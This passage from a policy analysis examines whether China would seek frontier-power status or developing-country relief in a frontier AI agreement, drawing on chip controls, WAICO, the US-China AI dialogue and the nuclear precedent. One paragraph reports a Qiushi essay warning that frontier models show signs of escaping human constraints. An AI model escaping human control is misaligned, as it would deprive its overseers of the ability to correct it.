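The US has already traded access to chips for commitments. G42 gave up its Chinese partners to get US chips, and the Diffusion Rule would have doubled the chip cap for governments that gave security assurances. Diplomacy also affects the controls. In November, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

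Permission to buy the chips would also be a large inducement, and it would cost the US Treasury nothing because Chinese customers would pay for the chips themselves. The bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. By comparison, the Multilateral Fund's record budget was $965 million for three years.

The main American objection to offering China chips is that frontier training runs on them, which is also why China values them. The Multilateral Fund paid for substitutes for CFCs, whereas the United States would be rewarding China for accepting limits by giving it more of the thing being limited. If China later expelled the inspectors, the United States could stop selling new chips but could not take back those already delivered. Congress would probably object as well. At the December hearing, both the Republican chairman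 and the senior Democrat said the sales had put national security at risk, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

China would have its own reasons to refuse. The United States has allowed, halted and restored H20 sales, and H200 sales lasted less than a year, so a Chinese negotiator would want the duties to lapse if chip sales stopped. Article 5 parties could similarly plead that promised money had not arrived. American negotiators would be very unlikely to accept that condition, because any trade dispute might then end the inspections. China also regards the controls as an abuse, so it may not see their removal as a concession that calls for one in return, and large chip imports would undercut Huawei.

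The choice of chip makes a deal even harder. Washington was willing to sell H200 chips, but Beijing rejected most of them. Chinese developers evidently want Blackwell chips, which Washington is least willing to sell.

If the United States relaxes its chip controls, it may also well do so in exchange for minerals, and then it could not offer the same relaxation for AI duties. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, China's suspension of its minerals ban was about to expire and their trade truce was due to run out on 10 January, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Yet at that meeting, just after the new chip rule, the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China was evidently willing to talk about AI safety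 without first getting relief from the controls.

Renting chips to Chinese companies would be easier for the United States to accept than selling them. The chips would stay in a third country, where inspectors could check that Chinese customers were serving users and not training a frontier model, and Washington could cut off access if they broke the terms. The November rule already requires a licence for this kind of service, so BIS could make monitoring a condition of the licence. China would have to let foreigners monitor its companies' computing and would remain dependent on a supplier that has repeatedly changed its policy. It might accept those terms for extra capacity, but rented chips probably wouldn't work as the main incentive for it to open its own data centres to inspection.

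## China's Global South diplomacy on AI

Chinese diplomats complain about American chip controls at international AI forums on behalf of all developing countries. They rarely ask for help for China itself, unlike in the ozone talks of 1989–90, when China wanted money before it would join. Since 2023, China has mostly used AI forums to offer training, infrastructure and open models to the Global South, a political label for developing countries as a group.

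### What China has asked for since 2023

In a submission to a United Nations panel on science and technology, China (2025) reprinted its main statements on AI. In the earliest, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China argued that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It wanted developing countries to have a bigger say in governing the technology and to receive help with it. It also recommended testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and didn't suggest exempting developing countries.

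The same text asks for "equal rules for all countries". Taken literally, that would rule out differentiation, including lighter duties for China. Chinese diplomats probably did not intend this, because the initiative also opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", China's term for American export controls. Still, another government could cite the equal-rules wording against China if China asked for easier terms.

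On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus Resolution 78/311, a non-binding Chinese proposal on helping countries build AI capacity. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, point out that a US-led Assembly resolution had already linked AI to the digital divide and to developing countries' capacity that March. China's UN mission said the Chinese resolution encouraged practical help for developing countries and a non-discriminatory business environment (quoted in Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026, *Framing AI at the UN*). Such an environment would also suit Chinese companies that face restrictions abroad.

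China followed the resolution in September 2024 with a capacity-building plan, which lists five goals and ten actions China would take. In the Chinese text, eight of the ten actions are things China is "willing" to do, such as building joint laboratories or sharing its experience of testing AI. The other two, both about training, use a firm "will". In the more specific of these, China promises ten courses by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. China also urges everyone to invest more, but the plan doesn't give a budget.

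In July 2025, China released its broadest text, a thirteen-point plan translated in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It covers computing power for the Global South, shared data, open-source software and the exchange of information about threats. Point 12 encourages "leading AI countries" to support developing ones through infrastructure, laboratories, training and shared platforms for safety assessments.

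### Provider or claimant

Point 12 of the AI plan is the best evidence of how China sees itself in AI. It encourages countries that are strong in AI to help others, which clearly makes China a provider, whatever its income per person. But because the plan only encourages this help, China has not accepted a duty to pay, and the climate treaties don't require it to pay either.

Cai and Guan also leave China out of the group that needs help. They define the Global South in AI as countries outside the core of the industry and of rule-making, and they treat China as one of three leading powers, along with the United States and the European Union. They are academics and don't speak for the government, but they presented the report at the government's AI conference.

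Some passages in the official texts would let China ask for something for itself:

- *Export controls.* China opposes barriers to the supply of AI technology. This is a request for relief, but from other countries' restrictions and not from duties of its own.
- *Infrastructure.* A declaration issued at the 2024 Shanghai AI conference calls for "fair distribution of AI infrastructure". China could cite this if an agreement limited compute, since it has far less per person than the United States.
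- *Safety standards.* The 2024 plan supports international standards for assessing AI risks that take developing countries' interests into account. The 2025 plan asks for respect for "development differences". These phrases come closest to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

None of them asks for a grace period, lighter reporting or money for China.

This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the texts would have imposed a heavy obligation on China. China's ministries asked for ozone money only after studying what giving up CFCs would cost. If a draft treaty required inspections of Chinese data centres, officials in Beijing might find the phrase about development differences useful. China can also give aid while defending its developing-country status, as it does in the climate talks.

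### Who joined WAICO

WAICO, the Shanghai-based organisation that China proposed in July 2025, is the most ambitious product of this diplomacy. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The table uses the membership list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards.

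| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Zambia, Mozambique, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
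| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The later dates come from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 account for nearly half of the world's land and population. Based on rounded population figures, the population share is nearer 40%, and about two-fifths of those people live in China.

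### What the WAICO agreement requires

The agreement gives the organisation four purposes: making AI available to everyone, creating fair conditions for developing it, narrowing the gap in access, and dealing with its risks. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes in an article-by-article review (2026) that the agreement covers only civilian AI. The organisation is meant to match members that need technology with members that can supply it, help build capacity, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source work. Its listed functions do not include inspecting data centres, testing models or limiting training.

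The main duty Magliveras describes is to pay annual dues. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, will base them on each member's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. That system has ten classes, plus a special one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. China could in principle use this clause to ask for lower dues, but as the organisation's founder and host, it has more reason to pay generously.

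The Council can take a decision only if two-thirds of its members attend. It first seeks consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would then be enough if nobody abstained. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29 members, but 14 would be needed if the minimum of 20 attended and all voted.

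He mentions no veto and no requirement for separate majorities of richer and poorer members like the one developing countries won in the ozone treaty. The other members could therefore formally outvote China, but they would find it hard to run the organisation against the wishes of its host and most capable supplier.

Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and that a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first country to ratify. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so it then needed two more. Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually adopt binding principles without a new treaty. If it did, members would have to decide whether those principles bound China and Lesotho equally. For now, China has no frontier obligations under WAICO to seek relief from.

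### Open models as aid

China's most useful offer to poorer countries may be its open-weight models. At a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, China called its cheap open models a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, while the United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026) reports that in September Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The community would promote cooperation on language models, applications and technical training.

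A university in Zambia can adapt an open model to a local language without asking the developer's permission, and the developer can't later cut it off. But the university still needs chips to run the model, and China has few advanced chips to spare. Cai and Guan cite a count of about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6% of the number in the United States.

Open models could also give China a new argument for lighter duties. A frontier agreement might require strict tests before a developer releases a model's weights, or forbid the release of some models. China could object that such rules would deprive poor countries of the models they can afford. This argument would not depend on whether China was a developing country, and developing countries might well support it.

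The argument would be reasonable for most models, since a modest one that translates farming advice poses little danger. It would be much weaker for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, because hospitals in poor countries are often badly protected and would be among the easier targets. China's own 2025 plan leaves room for limits, since it calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and for the free flow of only "non-sensitive" technical resources.

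### Countries that stayed out

Many governments came to Shanghai in July without signing. Official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the AI conference that opened the day after the ceremony, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Singapore were not on SESEC's list in August. India negotiates alongside China in the climate talks, but that shared position evidently doesn't carry over to AI.

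Cai and Guan's work helps to explain the pattern. They sort countries by what they are able to do in AI and by what they want from its governance, which gives four types:

| Type | Examples | Membership of WAICO on the August list |
|---|---|---|
| Puts development first | Most African Union members | 13 African states |
| Balances between different sets of rules | Southeast Asian countries | Seven, without Singapore, Thailand or the Philippines |
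| Wants its own technology and rules | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Only Brazil of these four |
| Relies on outside bodies for its rules | Pacific and Caribbean islands | Cuba and Dominica; no Pacific island |

The third group has the most money and skill in AI, and three of the four countries named in it stayed away. They need Chinese training courses less, and the Gulf states could lose a good deal if Washington restricts their access to chips. This explanation is inferred from the list, and absence doesn't prove opposition, since a government may be waiting to see what the organisation does.

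Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will soon act as a single bloc in AI. They expect looser cooperation on particular needs, such as affordable computing power and data in local languages. They also argue that signing up developing countries is easy, but that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models and access compute. WAICO so far has signatories but no programmes, so it does not yet meet that standard.

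Some countries are working with both China and the United States. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). He also went to Washington to sign a statement on private investment, light regulation and secure supply chains, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Kazakhstan evidently did not join WAICO to side with China against the United States.

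Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, told the Shanghai conference that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first needed a chance to take part in the AI economy. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reported that he also wanted Mongolia to develop AI with China and other countries. Mongolia was not on the August list. It has no frontier developers, so his worry about early regulation hardly applies to frontier obligations. But that worry could make governments like Mongolia's sympathetic if China asked for more time.

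Others see WAICO as a chance to be heard. The RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, six of whose members signed, welcomed it in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as a step towards rules that also consider countries still building their digital capacity. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW was more detached, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

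### Solidarity, votes and markets

Chinese officials say they conduct AI diplomacy out of solidarity with countries that the leading powers have left behind. They have kept some of their promises. Within two months of the 2024 UN resolution, China and the UN held a workshop in Shanghai for representatives of nearly 40 countries. However, workshops cost little, so a government with purely selfish motives might hold them too.

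A second explanation is that China wants votes. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are a large majority. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło ask whether China prefers the UN out of principle or because it expects to do well there. Developing countries have helped China before. In 2023, eight states spoke against the American attempt to reclassify China under the ozone treaty, or against the reasoning behind it, and four of them (Brazil, Cuba, Russia and Venezuela) have since joined WAICO. These four were already friendly to China, so WAICO may be rewarding existing supporters more than winning new ones. Votes would also matter less in a frontier agreement than in the ozone treaty, because most of the obligations would depend on what the United States and China accept.

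The commercial explanation has more support in the WAICO agreement. Few members have much AI technology to sell, so an organisation that matches supply with demand will mostly find customers for Chinese companies. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Cai and Guan recommend contracts that leave countries free to change suppliers, which suggests they take this risk seriously with any supplier. The buyer can still benefit from a sale. Kenya, for example, may get a cheaper health service from a Chinese model even if China's aim is to increase exports.

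### Is China deliberately vague?

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, of the University of Lodz in Poland, conclude that China's language on AI is vague on purpose. In their view, words like "fairness" and "inclusiveness" attract a broad coalition without committing China to any legal standard that others could enforce.

Researchers collected 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, and marked each passage that dealt with one or more of seven themes, including AI. They counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as each of the other six. The table compares those counts with how common each theme was overall.

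| Theme | Share of all marked passages, leaving out AI | Share of AI's links to other themes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 34% | 40% |
| Society | 24% | 9% |
| Security | 24% | 13% |
| Governance | 8% | 29% |
| Economy | 8% | 7% |
| Hegemony and the West | 3% | 2% |

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło stress that AI appears most often with development. But Chinese diplomats often talk about development anyway, so a large share was to be expected. The stronger result is for governance, which appears with AI nearly four times as often as its overall share would suggest, while security appears only about half as often as its share would suggest. Chinese diplomats evidently want to discuss who makes the rules for AI, and spend less time on the dangers that a frontier agreement would address.

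The counts can't show that the vagueness is deliberate, because the study has no speeches from other countries for comparison and most diplomats at the UN speak in generalities. The study also lists data governance among the subjects China avoids, although China's longer plans discuss privacy, cross-border data and the security of training data.

In the texts it submitted to the UN panel, China supports testing, traceable systems and human control, but never explains how one government would check another's compliance. Nor does it specify which countries count as developing, though safety standards are supposed to respect their interests. China could therefore sign a frontier agreement with the same duties as the United States, or ask for easier terms, without contradicting anything it has told the Global South.

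## Whether China prefers a seat among the frontier powers

China's speeches to developing countries don't reveal which role it would choose if an agreement on frontier AI made it choose. Its dealings with the United States and other countries that develop or test advanced models are better evidence. There are three plausible hypotheses about what it wants:

- *Recognition.* China wants other governments to treat it as a frontier power, equal to the United States. If so, it should seek out small meetings with the Americans, call itself a leading AI country and accept the same duties as they do.
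- *Relief.* China wants developing-country terms. It should prefer bodies where developing countries have a majority, and ask for later deadlines, lighter reporting or money before it accepts anything costly.
- *Choice by forum.* China uses whichever identity gets it the better terms in a given body, so it might call itself a leading power in one meeting and a developing country in another.

Almost any mixture of behaviour fits the forum hypothesis, so testing it would require predicting China's choice from the terms on offer before China makes it.

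### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley agreement on testing, the next day | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
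| *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

At Bletchley, China joined the United States and 27 other countries in warning of "substantial risks" from the misuse of frontier AI and from problems controlling it (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). China gained recognition by signing the declaration and took on no binding obligations. Its absence from the testing agreement is weak evidence of reluctance, because British ministers had said beforehand that they might keep some sessions for like-minded countries.

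The 2025 Paris statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, which suited China's message to the Global South. Xi sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, as his representative. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series hosted by a developing country, so it would have been a natural place to ask for special terms. But its declaration was voluntary, so China had few obligations to seek exemption from.

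The two texts from late 2026 are harder to reconcile with the recognition hypothesis. They dealt with frontier models much more specifically, and China joined neither. Perhaps it saw little prestige in joining without the United States, although it had done so in Paris in 2025. The relief hypothesis fits no better, since China does not appear to have asked for a developing-country clause in either text.

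### China's AI safety body

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, on the sidelines of the 2025 Paris summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. The British and American institutes test models themselves, but CnAISDA did not seem set up to do so, though some of its member institutions had run tests of their own.

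Several of its leading figures are well connected, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Its listed address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leaders say they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but its exact relationship to the state is unclear.

CnAISDA is some of the better evidence that China wants recognition as a frontier power. China usually prefers to discuss AI at the UN, but it created this body to talk to frontier countries outside the UN. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to take part in global discussions, and less out of concern about catastrophic risks. A government that wanted relief from testing would have had little use for such a body, although CnAISDA also let China join these discussions without imposing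 any tests on its own developers.

Even the name varies with the audience. The English version puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese one puts development first.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

The Chinese and US governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed it within their trade negotiations for the first time, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a dialogue in New York, according to a commerce ministry briefing (CCTV News and Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Discussing AI in trade negotiations treats the two countries as equals, but it also makes it easy for either to trade AI safety against tariffs.

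On 24 September Xi told Trump at the White House that China and the United States were both "major countries in AI" and should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language account uses the phrase 人工智能大国, which means "a great power in AI". *Xi calls for 'healthy' competition between China and US* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Xi also spoke of a shared "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". He did not call China a developing country in either account.

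The two governments then published almost identical texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together.

| Subject | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Standing | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
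| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text does not limit the dialogue to machines that surpass humans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference in dates matters slightly more, because "by November" would allow an earlier meeting.

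Neither text gives either country easier terms, but both impose hardly any duties. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

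The two sides disagree more about what the dialogue should lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 28 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

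Within four days, China presented itself as an AI great power in Washington and as a defender of the UN in Beijing, which fits the forum hypothesis. But Guo did not ask for lighter duties. The two statements differed in where China wanted to make rules, and China could want both a seat beside the United States and rule-making at the UN, where it has many friends.

### Whether the November exchange took place

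As of early December, neither government appears to have announced the promised exchange. It may have happened quietly, or the presidents' meeting may have replaced it.

Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account lists He Lifeng among those present but doesn't mention a session of the dialogue.

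Five days later, the Chinese magazine Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri with a caption that still described the next dialogue as due in November. Both lead negotiators had been in China for the summit and could have met there. If they did, it is odd that neither government has claimed credit for the meeting.

In the Shenzhen account, China was also willing to report that Trump named "super intelligence" (超级智能) as a field for cooperation, but not to adopt the term. Xi's remarks use the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

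### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November, Bessent described a more specific result, telling the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He then said that no *major* military operation should start without a human. The first rule would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second, narrower rule might not.

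China's account of the Shenzhen meeting refers only to human control of AI in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment.

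If Bessent's account is right, China accepted the same restriction as the United States on a subject it cares about deeply. In February 2026 both countries had declined to join some 35 others in a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. China's willingness to agree with Washington on what it would not sign in a larger group favours the recognition hypothesis. But China gives up very little by entering an unpublished understanding that nobody can check, so this is a weak test of whether it would accept equal duties.

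### What Chinese officials and scholars say

The most detailed Chinese description of the dialogue's agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In it, people involved on the Chinese side set out three aims for November: the two countries would discuss what counts as a major risk, settle which incidents to report, and place AI in a wider framework. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the reporting rules need deadlines and consequences for a country that fails to report.

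This comes close to calling for a binding duty, with no exception for developing countries. The last aim, though, combines recognition with solidarity, since it is for China to participate fully and for more countries to be heard. Yuyuan Tantian often signals official thinking, but it cannot commit the government to a position.

Zhang Rui (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, reaches a similar view. He wants China and the United States to manage their rivalry directly and agree minimum common standards for incident reports and safety tests. He also wants them to work through the UN to build developing countries' capacity, with China helping to provide the assistance.

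Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In a 2023 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also recommended that developers of the most advanced models prove to regulators that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. Neither proposal depends on the developer's nationality. Wasil and Durgin quote both, but they deliberately collected statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are in China.

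The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, has since used similar language. Its November 2026 essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said the essay's language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

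The essay weakens the case for relief in one respect. A Chinese government that believed the warning would gain little by excusing its own developers from safety tests, because a loss of control would harm China along with everyone else. It would still have reason to fear limits that left the United States ahead.

### The nuclear precedent

China has faced a similar choice in nuclear arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it qualified, along with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. These five may keep their weapons for the time being, though they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept international inspections to verify this.

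A country's income is not part of that test. China joined the treaty as a member of the privileged group in March 1992, when its income per person was a few hundred dollars a year. It had joined the Montreal Protocol as a developing country in June 1991, and it signed the climate convention in June 1992, again outside the group of developed countries.

These three decisions are the best evidence for the forum hypothesis, because in each treaty China took the category with the more favourable terms. Developing countries had lighter duties under the ozone and climate treaties, as great powers did under the nuclear treaty. If China chooses its category on this basis, its preference in AI will depend heavily on what a frontier power gets in return for its duties, such as a vote on the rules or the right to continue training frontier models.

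Although China is a great power, it has not accepted the limits on nuclear weapons that the two largest nuclear powers accepted. During Trump's first term, the United States pressed China to join its arms talks with Russia. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its nuclear arsenal to China's level. When the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, China again declined to join negotiations.

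The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 China had at least 600 nuclear warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. China's arsenal was growing quickly but was still about a sixth the size of the American one. The United States has a similar lead in AI computing power, with roughly five to eight times as much as China.

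### Being behind is different from being poor

China argues that it should stay out of U.S.-Russian nuclear limits because those two countries have much larger arsenals. Britain and France, which are rich but also have much smaller arsenals, have stayed out too. China could therefore make the same argument about AI even after it became a high-income country. This would be a third claim, separate from asking for equal treatment as a frontier power or relief as a developing country.

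| Question | Leniency for being poor | Leniency for being behind |
|---|---|---|
| What would negotiators measure? | Income or administrative capacity | Distance from the leader |
| Who else might qualify? | Malawi or Lesotho | France, Britain or another country with developers behind the leader |
| What would the country ask for? | Time, money or lighter reporting | Room to catch up, or cuts by the leader first |
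| When would the claim end? | When the country had enough money and skill | When it caught up or the leader cut back |

Chinese officials could argue that the United States should not ask China to accept an AI lead that American policy is designed to preserve. They do not seem to have said this in public, but parts of the argument are already in circulation. Zhang Rui acknowledges that the United States leads in private capital, chips, cloud computing and the best models. He warns that if either country feared the other was gaining a decisive advantage, it would invest more, and the other would respond. A China Daily editorial in November accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

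American officials make the argument easier for China. Bessent told CNBC that American developers had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Being behind is a reason to object to limits. The nuclear case suggests it could also become a reason to object to reporting, though it seems at first to have little to do with testing or incident reports. China doesn't publish the number of its warheads, partly because a smaller force is safer if a stronger rival doesn't know its size and location. Chinese AI developers have a similar motive for secrecy, because a full declaration of the chips used in a training run could show the United States which rented or smuggled hardware to cut off next. China might therefore resist disclosure even if it had all the staff it needed, and a capacity clause like the one in the Paris Agreement would not address that objection.

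### Conduct that would tell the hypotheses apart

The evidence so far suggests that China prefers recognition as a frontier power to relief from obligations, at least in talks with the United States. China has described itself as an AI great power, created a body to meet its foreign counterparts and discussed incident reporting without asking for easier terms. However, these steps have required little of China, and in the ozone talks it stated how much money it wanted only once it knew what compliance would cost.

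The incident channel could provide the first real test of China's motives. Suppose the two governments were negotiating a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. If China accepted the deadline and the same penalty for missing it, that would be evidence that it wanted recognition as a frontier power. If it asked for 72 hours because its agencies were short of specialists, that would be evidence that it wanted relief from some obligations. If it accepted the deadline but refused to reveal which chips had run the model, it would more likely be acting out of fear of the stronger side.

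A proposal to limit computing power would make these claims easier to tell apart. If China mainly wanted equality, it would ask for the same limit as the United States. If it claimed to be poor, it might ask for an allowance based on population or income. If it claimed to be behind, it would ask the United States to cut first, as it has done with nuclear warheads.

A request based on poverty ought to weaken once China crosses the World Bank's high-income line, but one based on being behind would not. Time may therefore also help distinguish the two. Testing the forum hypothesis requires comparing China's positions on the same duty in two forums. The hypothesis would gain support if China accepted equal reporting in talks with Washington but defended easier terms for itself at the UN or in WAICO.

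Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The United States is the host and, as Stan reports, has asked the group not to govern AI, so the summit is unlikely to force China to choose between developing-country status and a seat among the frontier powers.

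## The case for lighter AI duties for China, premise by premise

China has not asked for lighter duties on frontier AI, but its diplomats could build the case from principles they already use on climate and trade. It would go roughly like this:

1. A state should have lighter duties if it contributed less to a problem, has less capacity to act on it, or has greater development needs.
2. In AI, China contributed less than the United States, has less capacity and has greater needs.
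3. So China's frontier AI duties should be lighter than those of the United States.

The "or" in the first premise helps China, because it would have to win on only one of the three grounds.

### What the first premise supports

No general rule of law extends common but differentiated responsibilities to AI, so the premise needs a moral defence. The philosopher Henry Shue gave one for the environment in *Global environment and international inequality*, drawing three principles from everyday ideas of fairness. First, those who gained by imposing burdens on others should carry extra burdens later. Second, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Third, when some people have far more than enough, it is unfair not to guarantee everyone the essentials of a decent life.

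Shue concludes from each of the three principles that rich industrial states should initially pay for protecting the environment. People who lack essentials would "still have to agree to act cooperatively", he writes, but others should cover their costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* also distinguishes between who should act and who should pay. A developing country might have a duty to use clean technology while richer countries have a duty to pay for it.

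Even if China were right on all three grounds, it would follow only that others should bear some of its costs. To justify lighter duties, China would also have to show that money and technical help could not solve the problem. That is sometimes true of emissions, since a family with no fuel but coal can't stop burning it tomorrow, but it is much harder to believe of a safety test.

Some Chinese experts have already applied differentiated responsibility to AI. The World Internet Conference report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommends sharing responsibilities according to each country's development, technology and ability to govern. It cites the climate principle and the WTO's special treatment as models. But the same recommendation makes "technologically leading developers" responsible for assessing and governing frontier models. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the model developer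 MiniMax contributed to the report, and their own companies could well carry those duties under this recommendation.

### Contribution: does AI have accumulated emissions?

Some of the carbon dioxide from nineteenth-century factories is still in the air, so old emissions add to today's warming. The risk from AI models doesn't accumulate in the same way. A model trained in 2020 and since retired adds almost nothing to the danger from one trained this year. Most of the risk comes from the newest models and from whoever trains and releases them.

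Some effects of past AI development do accumulate, though. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and developers everywhere have used it since. Released model weights stay in circulation. The revenue, chips and experience gained from one model help a developer build the next. American companies have gained the most from this accumulation, so China can fairly say that Americans started the race and took most of the profit, while the whole world shares the danger.

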